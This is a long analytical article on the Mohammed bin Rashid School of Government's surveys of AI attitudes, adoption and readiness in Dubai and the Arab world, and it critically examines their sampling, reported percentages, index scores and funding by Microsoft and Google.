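# The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government's research on AI readiness and adoption in the Arab world

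## The school and its 2017 survey of Arab attitudes to AI

The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) is a public policy school in Dubai. It teaches officials, publishes policy research and runs conferences, and since 2017 part of its research has dealt with artificial intelligence in Arab countries. Some of that work concerns AI readiness, meaning how far a government, organisation or country has the skills, data, infrastructure and rules it needs to use AI. Other work looks at AI adoption, which is the use of AI in an organisation's work, from trials to routine operation. Its AI research began with a survey asking ordinary internet users what they thought of the technology.

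The school opened in 2005 as the Dubai School of Government, set up with the cooperation of the Harvard Kennedy School. Its patron is Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, ruler of Dubai and vice-president and prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The school offers master's degrees in public policy and public administration, executive education for senior officials, and applied research, according to the profile at the back of Fadi Salem's *The Arab World Online 2017* (2017). Salem was then the school's director of research and policy advisory. He has led its work on digital policy and now directs its Centre for Future of Government.

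A school in this position has good access to governments. It trains the people who run ministries, so it is well placed to get interviews and data from them and to share its findings with them. But these ties also make it harder for the school to study governments independently. In 2016, for example, it published a study of Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital programme, for the World Government Summit, an annual UAE government event. The school's patron led the government that ran the programme and hosted the summit. That does not make the study wrong, but a reader has reason to ask which questions such a school would prefer to avoid.

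The questionnaire for the 2017 report covered whether people worried about online censorship and monitoring by the authorities, a subject a timid institution would have avoided. But Salem published the AI answers only for the region as a whole, so they didn't reflect badly on any single government.

### Who answered, and how they got there

The school produced the report with Bayt.com, a large Middle Eastern job site, and released it on 25 October 2017. It was the third in a series that the school had produced since 2013. Most of the report concerns phones, messaging apps, online spending and passwords, and about three pages cover AI. The survey predates the general-purpose chatbots that most people now mean by AI, and respondents were thinking of driverless cars, drones, customer-service bots and assistants such as Siri.

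The survey ran online, in Arabic and English, from August to October 2017. It drew 19,869 people from 22 Arab countries, with the largest groups in Egypt (21%), Saudi Arabia (14%), Algeria (11%) and Morocco (11%), and 7% in the UAE. Men made up 75% of respondents. By age, 43% were between 20 and 29, another 33% were in their thirties, and 6% were 50 or over. Of all respondents, 37% worked in the private sector, 17% worked in the public sector and 25% were "unemployed", a category that included retired people and homemakers as well as those looking for work.

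The methodology annex names an online survey tool but does not explain who was invited to take the survey or where the link appeared. The survey may have gone out largely to Bayt.com's own users, though the report does not confirm this. The acknowledgements thank Bayt.com's team for its contribution to data collection, and the site had more than 29 million registered professionals. In addition, 77% of respondents said they used the internet for career and job searching every month, almost as many as read the news online (79%).

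The survey used a non-random sample, meaning that its respondents were not drawn by chance from the whole population, so its percentages need not hold for that population. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, which makes it possible to calculate how far luck might have shifted the result. For 19,869 randomly chosen people, the margin of error on a figure near 50% would be about 0.7 percentage points either way. That calculation does not apply here. People who see a link and choose to click on it may differ from those who do not, and collecting more responses this way does not remove the difference.

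Suppose that 55% of the men in a survey and 71% of the women worry about AI. If the sample has three men for every woman, 59% of respondents will be worried, compared with 63% in a population split evenly between the sexes. An analyst can correct for this by giving women's answers more weight, but cannot do the same for traits that nobody measured, such as a liking for technology or a current need for a job.

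Salem describes the sample as largely representative of internet users in the region, and some of the evidence supports him. He reports that each country's share of respondents follows its share of internet users, and that the male majority matches estimates of who was online. But the report's age figures conflict with his claim. The introduction states that nearly 65% of Arab internet users were between 15 and 24, yet only 3% of respondents were under 20 and 46% were under 30. (The 65% may be a slip for the share of young people who were online.) The respondents also look unusually familiar with technology. 47% rated their technical skills as moderate or advanced, and 81% said they knew of blockchain applications, which would be remarkable for any general public in 2017.

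Even a perfect sample of internet users would have left out most Arabs, since by the report's estimate only 42% of the region's population was online. The annex also gives a "response rate" of around 50%, but this is a completion rate, based on the 9,701 of the 19,869 people who answered every question. Calculating a response rate would require knowing how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

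The survey can show that certain worries were common among a large group of internet-connected, mostly male, mostly working-age Arabs. Its ranking of those worries is probably more reliable than the exact level it reports for any of them. It is weak evidence about governments. Roughly 3,400 respondents worked in the public sector, but they answered as private individuals, and the report does not separate their views on AI from everyone else's. The survey also did not measure whether any ministry was using AI or was able to.

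### What they said about AI

The most widely repeated figure was 59%, which Salem's text gives as the share of internet users concerned about AI "in general or on AI-related application". A highlighted box on the same page shortens this to concern about AI applications in general, which is a slightly different claim. AI worried people most, followed by autonomous vehicles and drones, both of which the report also counts as AI-based. Only 8.7% of respondents had no concerns about any of the emerging technologies listed, which also included 3D printing, cryptocurrencies and sharing-economy services.

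A second set of figures covers particular worries about AI. About 71% of respondents were concerned about what AI does to their privacy, which is puzzling because fewer were worried about AI at all.

The report does not explain this. Its chart of AI concerns gives the answer options and percentages, but not the wording of the question or the number of people who answered it. Everyone may have seen the list, and some people who had not called themselves concerned when the question was vague may have chosen privacy once they saw it as an option. Or the list may have been shown only to those who had already said they were concerned, in which case the 71% is a share of the 59%.

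The second explanation seems more likely because of the answers on drones. Some 63% were concerned about the safety of drones, but only 59% were concerned about AI or any AI-related application. If drones count as AI-based, the 63% cannot be a share of all respondents. The figures are consistent if it is a share of those who had already expressed a concern. However, Salem's text attributes the 71% to "respondents" without qualification. The right-hand column below recalculates the AI figures on the narrower reading.

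| Concern, with the example respondents saw | Share in the report | Share of all respondents, if only the concerned 59% answered |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy (AI facilitates infringement of privacy) | 71% | about 42% |
| Safety (AI applications cause accidents) | 53% | about 31% |
| Ethics (machines cause loss of life) | 51% | about 30% |
| Abuse of power (use of AI in public policy) | 48% | about 28% |
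| Economy (AI causes loss of jobs) | 46% | about 27% |

Privacy is well ahead and jobs come last on either reading, but the levels differ greatly. A labour ministry would draw rather different conclusions if nearly half of users feared for jobs than if about a quarter did.

The row on abuse of power is the most relevant to governments and the hardest to interpret. The option combined a general fear that someone in authority will misuse AI with a specific example, the use of AI in public policy. Respondents who ticked it might have objected to algorithms in welfare decisions or to police surveillance, or simply distrusted the state. The questions on bots are a little more precise. Respondents largely approved of bots for customer service, marketing, personal assistance and gaming, but 53% were worried about political bots, which are automated accounts that push a view or attack opponents.

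Despite their worries, many respondents said they would use various technologies if these became available at a reasonable cost. Half (49.6%) said they would use a driverless car and about a quarter said they would not, even though safety was the leading concern about such cars, at 61%. More than 70% were willing to use 3D printing, and 44% were willing to use drones. The report calls this willingness "readiness", but consumers' willingness to try a product has little to do with AI readiness in the sense of a government's skills, data and rules.

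### Two stories from one report

The school and the press could therefore emphasise either willingness or worry, and the school led with willingness. Its announcement, published as Al Bawaba's *Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government Releases Arab World Online 2017 Report* (2017), described readiness for the new technologies as high in the region and chatbots as mostly welcome before turning to privacy, safety and ethics. In it, Salem himself gave the 59% figure and called AI a priority for government policy. Gulf News' *Arab World Online 2017 Report released* followed the announcement closely, under a line describing the region as "ready for technological leap".

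Khaleej Times opened instead with the finding that more than half of internet users were concerned about AI. It reported the 59%, the 70-odd per cent on privacy and the 46% on jobs side by side without noting that they did not obviously fit together. Al Bawaba's adapted version of the story, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), carried the subtitle "The Arab World is Skeptical", although the respondents were a self-selected group of internet users, three-quarters of them men. Al Bawaba had also carried the school's upbeat announcement.

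In an interview with Khaleej Times, Salem attributed the worry to misleading information, a limited understanding of what AI can do, and existing practices that people had reason to dislike. He said the technology was "under-regulated" and poorly understood by governments as well as the public, which left much room for misuse. This was his interpretation, since the published AI findings include no test of what respondents knew. He then praised the appointment of the UAE's new minister for AI as a "positive step forward" that could help remove such worries. That view is reasonable, and many people with no tie to the government would have agreed, but Salem was a researcher at a school under the prime minister's patronage, praising an appointment in that prime minister's government. A survey of public worries also cannot show that a new ministry will reduce them.

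Bayt.com's chief executive, Rabea Ataya, told the same paper that people trade data about their habits for convenience, and that they mainly fear the data will fall into the wrong hands.

### Later surveys of Arab opinion

More recent polls cover matters that hardly came up in 2017. In November 2025 the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, asked about Arab reliance on foreign AI models and their effect on Arab values and identity. Among respondents, 73% thought that AI models influence Arab values. Asked about its direction, 55% called the influence neutral, 36% negative and 9% positive. Most (82%) saw a need for an Arab-made model, with 45% wanting researchers to lead its development and 36% wanting governments to do so.

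These numbers deserve very little weight. The Al Habtoor Research Centre collected answers through social media polls and emailed forms, warns that the results do not represent the population, and gives no sample size. The percentages suggest a sample of 22, because all of them, across seven questions, match a whole number of people out of 22: 4.5% is one person, 36% is eight and 82% is eighteen. If so, the "near-consensus" that the centre reports for an Arab model consists of eighteen people. The sample could also be a multiple of 22, but that would take a run of coincidences.

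Larger surveys in 2026 found more optimism. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in the West. This is a global result and doesn't measure Arab opinion specifically. *Saudis reveal AI optimism in new polling data* (Obaid, 2026) reported that the public in Saudi Arabia was hopeful about AI.

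The most direct comparison with 2017 comes from the FII Institute, the Saudi body behind the Future Investment Initiative conference in Riyadh. About 66% of its respondents in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA) expected AI to create more quality jobs than it destroys, a higher share than in the rest of the world, according to The National's *Mena leads world in AI jobs optimism as calls for regulation grow* (2026). This does not show that the region has stopped worrying since 2017, when 46% feared for jobs, because people can expect AI to create more good jobs overall and still fear losing their own. The school's survey offered people a list of possible harms, while the FII Institute asked them to forecast whether job gains would outweigh losses.

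## The 2023 study of AI adoption in Dubai, and other measures of government readiness

In 2023 the school moved from asking the public about AI to asking organisations. MBRSG's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Impact in Dubai* (2023) aimed to identify opportunities for and obstacles to AI adoption in the emirate, and to recommend policies suited to local law and conditions. The school conducted the study with the Dubai Digital Authority, usually called Digital Dubai, which runs the emirate's digital government programme. Microsoft, which sells AI products to governments and companies, supported the work.

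In a survey of organisations, one person usually answers for a whole department or firm. That person may not know what colleagues are doing, and may want the organisation to look good. A police force with thousands of staff counts the same as an office of thirty. Such a survey can show how many organisations run a chatbot or have an ethics policy, but not how many employees use the chatbot or have read the policy.

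MBRSG (2023) announced that it had sent three surveys to "hundreds of organisations" in Dubai's government and digital economy between 2021 and 2023. They covered digital transformation, data use, AI, blockchain and remote work, and one dealt with generative AI in government. The school did not state in its announcement how many organisations replied. Its executive president, Ali bin Sebaa Al Marri, spoke of "representative data", a claim that is hard to judge without that number.

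OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, less than four months before the school launched the report, so any answers about ChatGPT must date from those months. Some of the other answers could be two years older. The study describes Dubai's offices before generative AI was in wide use there.

### What government bodies and companies answered

Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, carried a longer version of the announcement that mostly reports results for government bodies and companies separately. Government bodies most commonly used AI in developing services, and their most common application was chatbots or virtual agents. They saw value in AI, but not all had an AI strategy or a system for managing AI ethics.

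Most of the government bodies that replied were considering or already implementing generative AI, mainly for customer service. A few early uses had appeared in knowledge management, planning and decision-making. They were most concerned about ethics, followed by the quality and availability of data, and then legal questions such as intellectual property.

The announcement gave no percentages for government bodies, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. It also grouped bodies that were considering AI with those implementing it, although only implementation is adoption and almost any office in early 2023 could truthfully have said it was considering ChatGPT.

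Of the companies that replied, 54% had a clear digital transformation plan and 37% had a working team or unit for it. Cloud computing was the most widely adopted advanced technology, and AI developers spent a larger share of their budgets on digital transformation than their peers. Only a small minority had fully applied blockchain, which companies mainly blamed on regulation and a lack of talent. None of these figures measures the rate of AI adoption.

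Salem, who co-wrote the report, also mentioned concerns about AI skills, the validity of data and the limits of software that processes Arabic, but did not attribute them to either group. The announcement gave only the subjects of the recommendations, which were data use, AI adoption and blockchain. The findings point to gaps in ethics and skills, but it is unclear from the announcement what rules or training the school proposed to fill them.

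Officials welcomed the report, though all the speakers at the launch came from the three bodies behind it. Younus Al Nasser of Digital Dubai called it "particularly timely" because Sheikh Mohammed had recently told the government to assess tools such as ChatGPT. He also said it would help to evaluate AI's effects on education, health and the media, though a survey of organisations' practices may be of limited use for that. Microsoft's general manager in the UAE, Naim Yazbeck, praised the government's approach and described his company's principles for responsible AI.

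The Dubai Media Office (2023), the emirate's official press service, published the school's text almost word for word. After the launch, the school held a closed meeting on ChatGPT with important government bodies, so the study may have had some influence that outsiders could not see.

### Dubai's next steps

In April 2025 Digital Dubai and the Dubai Future Foundation, another government body, launched the Dubai State of AI Report and an AI Policy for Government Entities. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025), the report examined more than 100 uses of AI in fields such as urban planning, healthcare, procurement and recruitment, many already in operation and others still in development. Digital Dubai looked at "high-impact, high-return" cases, so the report is closer to a catalogue of successes than a measure of adoption.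 It does not show how many departments had no AI or how many projects failed.

The policy gives all government departments a single framework for deploying AI. Its principles include explainability (people should be able to understand why a system produced a result) and interoperability (systems should work together).

Dubai Media Office and Zawya's *Digital Dubai and Dubai Future Foundation launch inaugural Dubai State of AI* both traced the policy to commitments made at the AI Retreat in 2024. Neither credited the school's 2023 study. Digital Dubai worked on both the policy and the study, so the study may have influenced the policy, but that is only a guess.

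In April 2026 Digital Dubai added a framework for coordinating AI across government. Matar Al Hemeiri of Digital Dubai said the framework would drive a shift from "isolated initiatives" to an integrated approach, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*. That suggests much of the government's AI was still in separate projects a year after the policy.

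### The school's survey of Dubai's employees

In the same week as the 2025 policy, the school released *Generative AI Adoption amongst Dubai Government Employees*, a study by Shaer, Subramani and Salem of the people who would have to follow the policy. The school worked with the emirate's human resources department to invite 47 government bodies to circulate an anonymous online survey, and 34 confirmed doing so. About 4% of the workforce, or 2,480 employees, took part, and 1,531 of them finished the survey. This was another non-random sample, and people who already used AI may have been keener to answer.

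By their own assessment, 36% of respondents had never used generative AI, 22% were beginners, 26% were intermediate users and 16% were advanced or expert. The executive summary gives 36% as the share of non-users and beginners combined, but the detailed results put that share at 58%. The stated end of the fieldwork also varies between May and November 2024, which matters because the technology was spreading quickly. The finding that 64% of senior managers used AI every week is based on only 40 people.

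The answers on ethics reveal the most about readiness. About 59% of users knew of no guidelines on AI ethics, although Dubai's ethical AI principles were already years old. A department could therefore have reported an ethics system in the 2023 study while most of its staff had never heard of it. In addition, 63% of users had received no training in generative AI but wanted some.

Among users, 97% reported at least one benefit, most often time saved or better work, and 55% had some concern about AI displacing jobs. The reported benefits are employees' own impressions, and the survey did not measure their output.

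Shaer and colleagues also interviewed the chief AI officers of five departments, chosen because they were already using generative AI successfully. The officers advised starting with processes that a department understands well and has orderly data for. They thought older kinds of AI were often a better fit than generative AI. Some departments blocked tools such as ChatGPT, but the officers accepted that staff would probably use them on their own phones.

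Shaer and colleagues recommended that departments share expertise instead of competing, train staff according to their jobs, and adopt common ethics guidelines. They also called for clear rules on sensitive data and human checks on AI output.

The press was more interested in jobs. Abdulla (2025), in *33% of Dubai government jobs at risk from AI*, led with the estimate that about a third of Dubai government jobs were highly exposed to generative AI. Clerical workers were the most exposed, with AI potentially able to do 24% of their tasks. Exposure is an estimate of what AI could do, so a highly exposed job won't necessarily disappear. But Shaer and colleagues based their estimate on GPT-4, a 2023 model, and newer models can do far more.

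### How an index scores Arab governments

An index combines many separate measures into one score, which makes it possible to compare countries without surveying anyone inside their governments. The best-known one in this field is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries for its latest edition, using 69 indicators under six headings:

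- policy capacity, including strategy, resources and international cooperation
- governance
- AI infrastructure, including computing power and data
- public sector adoption
- development and diffusion, meaning the AI industry, skills and use in the wider economy
- resilience to AI's social, economic and security risks

This edition measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", whereas earlier editions measured how ready it was to use AI in public services. A country's rank may therefore have changed since 2024 partly because the measure changed. Oxford Insights published wrong scores in December 2025 and corrected them in January 2026.

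In the corrected version, Arab countries range from Saudi Arabia (15th) and the UAE (19th) to Sudan (186th) and Yemen (191st). The MENA average is 45.51 out of 100, fifth among nine regions. Oxford Insights includes Israel, which came 16th, in MENA, so this is not an Arab average. The table gives rounded scores for nine Arab countries on three of the six headings.

| Country | World rank | Policy capacity | Public sector adoption | Resilience |
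|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 15 | 92 | 89 | 57 |
| UAE | 19 | 73 | 97 | 43 |
| Bahrain | 48 | 47 | 83 | 49 |
| Egypt | 52 | 100 | 60 | 61 |
| Jordan | 63 | 70 | 80 | 57 |
| Tunisia | 88 | 20 | 51 | 37 |
| Algeria | 89 | 66 | 26 | 34 |
| Iraq | 128 | 35 | 5 | 43 |
| Yemen | 191 | 0 | 17 | 7 |

The separate scores are more informative than the ranks. Tunisia and Algeria are next to each other in the ranking, but Algeria does much better on policy and Tunisia on adoption. A government can also write a good strategy long before its ministries use AI much. Egypt, for example, is one of only four countries in the world with full marks for policy capacity, but its adoption score is 60.

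The UAE scores 97 for adoption, second only to Estonia. However, Iida and colleagues count a government's ability to deliver services online as evidence of adoption, so part of the UAE's score may come from good digital services that don't use AI.

Scoring countries from outside also favours governments that publish a lot. Iida and colleagues think China's position understates its abilities, partly because its government discloses little about its initiatives. The same could be true of some Arab governments, while others may score better than their practice warrants. The school's Dubai studies looked inside departments, but they covered only one city.

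*National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026), a study for the Arab Monetary Fund, compared national strategies through computer analysis of their text.

### Surveys of officials across the region

The Arab public administration reports come closer to showing what officials think. The World Governments Summit in Dubai launches them with the Arab Administrative Development Organisation, a body of the League of Arab States. The school has helped with some of them, but they are not its own publications.

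The school's role was clearest in the 2023 edition, on digital transformation. MBRSG's *Arab Public Administration Report* (2023) describes a partnership with the school and more than 1,600 interviews with Arab officials. The experts involved included Salem and Yasar Jarrar, a member of the school's board of trustees.

The next edition of the World Governments Summit's *Arab Public Administration Report* (2024) focuses on AI and data. It covers how Arab governments use these technologies and their employees' related awareness and skills. Jarrar led the work, and researchers from the school contributed alongside others from the World Bank, Microsoft, universities and private firms.

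Al Khaleej's *73% من الموظفين الحكوميين العرب غير جاهزين لاستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الحكومات* (2024) reported in its headline that 73% of Arab government employees were not ready to use AI in government. The article never mentions the figure again, so it is unclear what "ready" meant or whether employees rated themselves. It also describes the sample in two ways, first as more than 1,600 government officials and later as 1,600 people from the public and private sectors. If the second description is right, the 73% is based on fewer than 1,600 government employees.

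The 2025 edition was about productivity, with AI as one of its themes. It drew on a survey of more than 1,600 civil servants, according to the World Governments Summit's *Arab Public Administration Report* (2025). That sample is reasonable for the region as a whole but small for single countries. If respondents came equally from all 22 Arab states, there would be about 73 from each, and even a random sample of 73 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

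The 2025–2026 edition dealt with practical models for adopting AI. Ohood Al Roumi, a UAE minister and deputy chair of the summit, summarised it shortly before the launch in *The UAE shows the difference between a government that uses AI* (2026). She wrote that adding AI to old bureaucracies brings limited results and sometimes new complications. She also wrote that the governments that moved fastest had invested in data governance, cybersecurity and systems that work together, but had not necessarily launched the most pilot projects. This is plausible and agrees with what the chief AI officers in Dubai said about data and processes. But Al Roumi used the finding to present the UAE as the model to follow and gave no figures for other countries.

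Jarrar presented the report in February 2026 in a session called "What Do the Numbers Reveal?". The UAE's federal human resources authority (FAHR) described the event in *Arab Government Administration Forum at the World Governments Summit 2026* (2026), which lists recommendations such as a national AI framework and faster changes to the law, but gives no numbers. It identifies Jarrar as a trustee of the school, but that does not make the report the school's work. Al Roumi credited the Arab Administrative Development Organisation.

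The Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026, a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, included Saudi Arabia but not the UAE or any other Arab state. About two-thirds of the Saudi respondents used AI tools every day, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* (2026). The ranking in that title covers only the ten countries surveyed.

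Civil servants across the region have answered surveys about technology and AI conducted for the summit and the Arab Administrative Development Organisation. The school helped with at least two of the resulting reports, but its own survey of government employees covered only Dubai.

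## The 2025 surveys of small AI firms

The school's 2025 study of the region, *Bridging the AI Divide* (Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem, October 2025), surveyed 327 AI and digital firms in ten Arab countries. It describes these firms as small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The study therefore covers governments only from the firms' point of view. A founder can report that a data law is hard to follow or that electricity costs too much, but is unlikely to know how many ministries use AI or whether civil servants have the skills for it.

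The same team, Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem, had already described the UAE firms in the sample. *The Artificial Intelligence SMEs Ecosystem in the UAE* (April 2025) covered 81 companies and compared some of their answers with the regional average.

The researchers also held dozens of interviews, along with roundtables and workshops. In their acknowledgements, they thank officials from ministries and regulators in Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Oman and Qatar, so some governments did contribute. But the percentages all come from firms. The officials' views appear mainly in the background chapters, where Alkhoudi and colleagues report that policymakers want AI to reflect regional and national values, but they raise without answering the question of who gets to decide what those values are.

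### An open invitation

The survey opened on 11 June 2024, the day of the AI Retreat, a large Dubai event for officials and companies. According to Aletihad's *Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, Google collaborate to empower AI SMEs* (2024), Salem invited all start-ups and SMEs in AI and digital transformation in the region to take part. This is therefore another non-random sample, and it may over-represent firms that knew the school or had a success to report. The report does not describe how else the school found firms or give the number that did not respond.

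About a third of the firms (34.3%) worked in business and professional services, followed by energy (11.6%) and finance (8.3%). Some sold AI products, while others used AI in an existing business such as a clinic or a shop. Firms in the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) made up 68% of the sample.

Even if the school had drawn these firms at random, the results for single countries would be imprecise. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* firms, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table gives this margin for the study's headline result of 69%. The number of firms in each country is inferred from the percentages in the regional report, which imply 82 firms in the UAE, although the UAE report gives 81.

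| Group | Share of sample | Firms (approx.) | Margin on a 69% result, if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten countries | 100% | 327 | 5 points |
| UAE | 25.1% | 82 | 10 points |
| Saudi Arabia | 16.8% | 55 | 12 points |
| Morocco | 16.5% | 54 | 12 points |
| Bahrain | 8.6% | 28 | 17 points |
| Egypt | 5.8% | 19 | 21 points |
| Tunisia | 1.5% | 5 | too few to calculate usefully |

A different answer from one Tunisian firm would have moved Tunisia's result by 20 points. Egypt, the most populous Arab country, contributed 19 firms, fewer than Kuwait.

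The mix of countries also affects the regional average, much as the surplus of men could have affected the 2017 survey's results. Because Gulf firms dominate the sample, the study's "MENA" figures are closer to Gulf figures with some North African and Jordanian firms added.

### How firms rated their countries and themselves

Of the firms surveyed, 69% rated their country's AI ecosystem as good (45%) or excellent (24%), 22% called it average, and about 9% called it poor or worse. "Ecosystem" here means the conditions around a firm, such as infrastructure, finance, skilled workers and rules.

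Firms were less positive about individual parts of the ecosystem. Fewer than a third rated regulation good or excellent, and funding received the most "poor" ratings and the fewest "excellent" ones. A firm may like its country's ecosystem because it has many customers there, yet rate the government's rules poorly, so the 69% is a poor measure of how well governments are doing.

Although 88% of firms agreed that they had the skilled AI staff they needed, only about a third rated their country's supply of talent positively. Alkhoudi and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Gulf cities have used generous visas and salaries to attract experts from abroad, while scholarships and coding courses have taught existing staff the basics. The second is that firms may have judged their needs by the small projects they were running at the time. Two or three specialists are enough for a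 trial, but a company that wanted to use AI throughout its business would soon need more.

The second explanation is more convincing, because imported experts should have improved the national ratings too. Managers may also have been reluctant to admit that their own team wasn't up to the job. The gap could be smaller than it looks, because the "positive" third may include only firms that chose the top rating. The paper likens the talent ratings to those for digital infrastructure, which about a third of firms called "excellent".

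In the UAE, 99% of firms were using generative AI or planning to. This figure combines plans with actual use, a weakness it shares with the school's 2023 results for Dubai's government bodies. Alkhoudi and colleagues acknowledge in their UAE report that much of this activity was still at the trial stage.

### What firms wanted from governments

The survey asked firms to choose the three government actions that would help them most. More investment in research came first (25.5%), followed by better access to AI education and training (24.4%), clear and supportive regulation (22.3%), and financial incentives such as tax breaks (17.9%).

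These figures are much more likely to be shares of all the choices made than shares of firms. Shares of all choices would add up to 100%, and the four most popular options add up to 90%, leaving about 10% for everything else. If the figures were shares of firms and every firm had picked three actions, the total would be 300%. No other option can have exceeded 17.9%, so it would take at least twelve more options to make up the difference. Reading the figures as shares of choices is still an inference, because the report doesn't explain how they were calculated. Firms may also have picked fewer than three actions each, so the table shows two possibilities.

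| Action | Share in the report | Share of firms, if each picked two | Share of firms, if each picked three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI research | 25.5% | 51% | about 77% |
| AI education and training | 24.4% | about 49% | about 73% |
| Clear and supportive rules | 22.3% | about 45% | about 67% |
| Financial incentives | 17.9% | about 36% | about 54% |

The order stays the same, but a minister would draw a different conclusion from the figures. Alkhoudi and colleagues write that nearly a quarter of SMEs want clear rules to be a priority, but the true figure could be as high as two-thirds. The top three priorities are also so close that their order means little.

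The answers on infrastructure follow the same pattern, with six problems adding up to about 93%. The cost of electricity is the largest at nearly 20%, followed by unreliable internet (17.9%) and the cost of internet (16.7%). But the UAE report, published six months earlier, gave 19.9% as the regional figure for unreliable internet and 16.7% for unreliable electricity. One of the two reports must have mislabelled its results. A government would need to know which before acting on the results, because cutting electricity tariffs would not make the supply more reliable.

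### Rules at home and across borders

Firms credited regulation with making AI more secure and trustworthy (29.1%) and opening up markets (28.1%). They blamed it for higher costs (22.6%) and slower innovation (21.2%). Customers may be more willing to share data with a start-up if the law protects it, but the start-up then has to pay for lawyers and security.

Firms could tick as many effects as they liked, so these percentages are probably shares of choices again. If so, 29.1% is a share of all the benefits ticked and 22.6% a share of all the harms, and the higher figures for benefits don't show that firms ticked benefits more often or see more good than harm in regulation. The UAE report has a better comparison, in which about 4% saw no benefits in regulation and about 15% saw no harms. This suggests a mildly favourable view, though it depends on around fifteen companies.

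It is also unclear what firms had in mind when they judged "regulation". Of the firms, 133 said they were very familiar with their country's AI rules, but only 31 said the same about its data rules. Alkhoudi and colleagues suggest that governments had publicised their national AI strategies widely. If so, some respondents may have been thinking of a strategy, which sets out a government's plans and usually places no duties on companies.

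The survey's most useful question for governments was about regulatory interoperability, or how far a firm that meets one country's rules can operate under another's without starting again. Of the firms surveyed, 31.5% had experienced problems with this, 58.6% had not, and 9.9% were unsure.

The paper presents the result as showing that about a third of firms working across borders have difficulties. But the 31.5% is a share of all firms in the sample, including those that sell only at home and have no foreign rules to deal with. If half the sample worked abroad, the share of those firms in difficulty could be as high as 63%. Firms will also have learned about conflicting rules from direct experience, so their answers are better evidence on this question than on the general state of their country.

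The UAE report gives the example of a health start-up that expands to Saudi Arabia and has to work through Saudi data and AI rules from scratch. How common this is remains unclear, because the report gives both "nearly 20%" and "about a third" in the same paragraph.

### Ethics on paper

About 73% of firms said they had at least partly introduced risk assessments, in which a company looks for harm its AI might cause. Only 24.8% had fully introduced evaluation by outsiders. Alkhoudi and colleagues conclude that firms have made more progress with internal policies than with checks that could expose a failure.

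That is a reasonable conclusion, but the two figures exaggerate the difference because only one includes partial measures. About 30% of firms had fully introduced risk assessments, only five points more than had fully introduced outside evaluation. Counting partial measures for both, the figures are 73% for risk assessments and about 67% for outside evaluation. It is unlikely that two-thirds of small firms had paid outsiders to examine their AI, and many may have counted a single conversation with a consultant.

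Outside evaluation costs money, and about 60% of firms said their budget limited their work on ethics at least somewhat. About 63% said the same of uncertainty over the rules. A government could help with both problems by publishing a clear standard and paying for some of the evaluations. The survey had no question about whether any government had inspected a firm's AI, so it provides little evidence about enforcement.

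### Do the UAE and Saudi Arabia lead?

When it launched the regional report, MBRSG (2025) said the findings showed the UAE and Saudi Arabia "emerging as regional leaders" in readiness for AI governance and in their start-up ecosystems. The survey is weak evidence for this claim, though it may well be true, since Oxford Insights also ranks the two countries first and second in the Arab world.

The results chapter gives no separate ratings from Saudi firms, or from firms in most of the other countries. Such ratings would be hard to compare anyway, because firms were rating their own countries and may have had different standards. In the UAE report, Alkhoudi and colleagues observe that the country tends to compare itself with the United States, China, Britain and Singapore. A founder in Dubai who compares the UAE with Singapore may rate similar conditions lower than a founder in Amman who compares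 Jordan with how it was five years ago.

Some figures are available for the UAE alone. About 73% of its firms had reached the pilot stage with machine learning, compared with 65% across the region including the UAE and about 62% without it. Even random samples of this size could produce an 11-point gap by chance.

Nearly 32% of UAE firms had experienced theft or misuse of their intellectual property, compared with about 46% of firms in the other nine countries. That gap would be barely statistically significant if the samples were random. Nearly 70% of UAE firms said regulatory uncertainty limited their compliance work, slightly more than in the region. This fits poorly with the school's praise for the UAE's regulatory clarity, although the difference is small.

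The UAE report relies heavily on outside rankings to support its claim of UAE leadership. It cites the country's 13th place in Oxford Insights' 2024 index and its fifth place among 36 countries in a Stanford University index of AI activity. These rankings are legitimate evidence, but they aren't findings of the survey.

The school's announcement of the UAE report went further, reasoning that the UAE "leads the region in per capita AI startup activity" because 25.1% of responses came from there (MBRSG, 2025). That share shows who answered a survey run from Dubai, and a per capita comparison would require a count of start-ups. The same reasoning would also put Bahrain ahead of the UAE by more than two to one, since Bahrain has roughly a seventh of the UAE's population but supplied about a third as many firms.

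### Who paid

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for both reports with a grant from its Digital Futures fund. The fund's purpose was to give $20 million to think tanks and universities and encourage debate about AI policy (Gosselink, 2023, *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI*). Google has since announced another $15 million for new recipients (Google, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*).

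Google's support for the study raises a concern because the company sells AI and cloud services in the region and has an interest in the rules the study examined. A study of what regulation costs business could help Google argue for lighter rules, even if all its figures are correct. Microsoft had also backed the school's 2023 study of Dubai.

Both reports carry a statement that describes the authors as independent researchers in the school's policy research department and says that the views are their own and not necessarily those of the school or Google.org. The statement does not explain whether Google commented on the questionnaire or saw drafts. The covers also describe the work as a partnership, which makes Google sound closer to the research than an ordinary donor.

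The text of *Bridging the AI Divide* offers some reassurance, because it makes points that Google would have had little reason to ask for. Alkhoudi and colleagues warn that a few large technology firms control most AI platforms and data, and that big companies can influence the rules smaller ones must follow. They also call strong ethical and safety guardrails essential.

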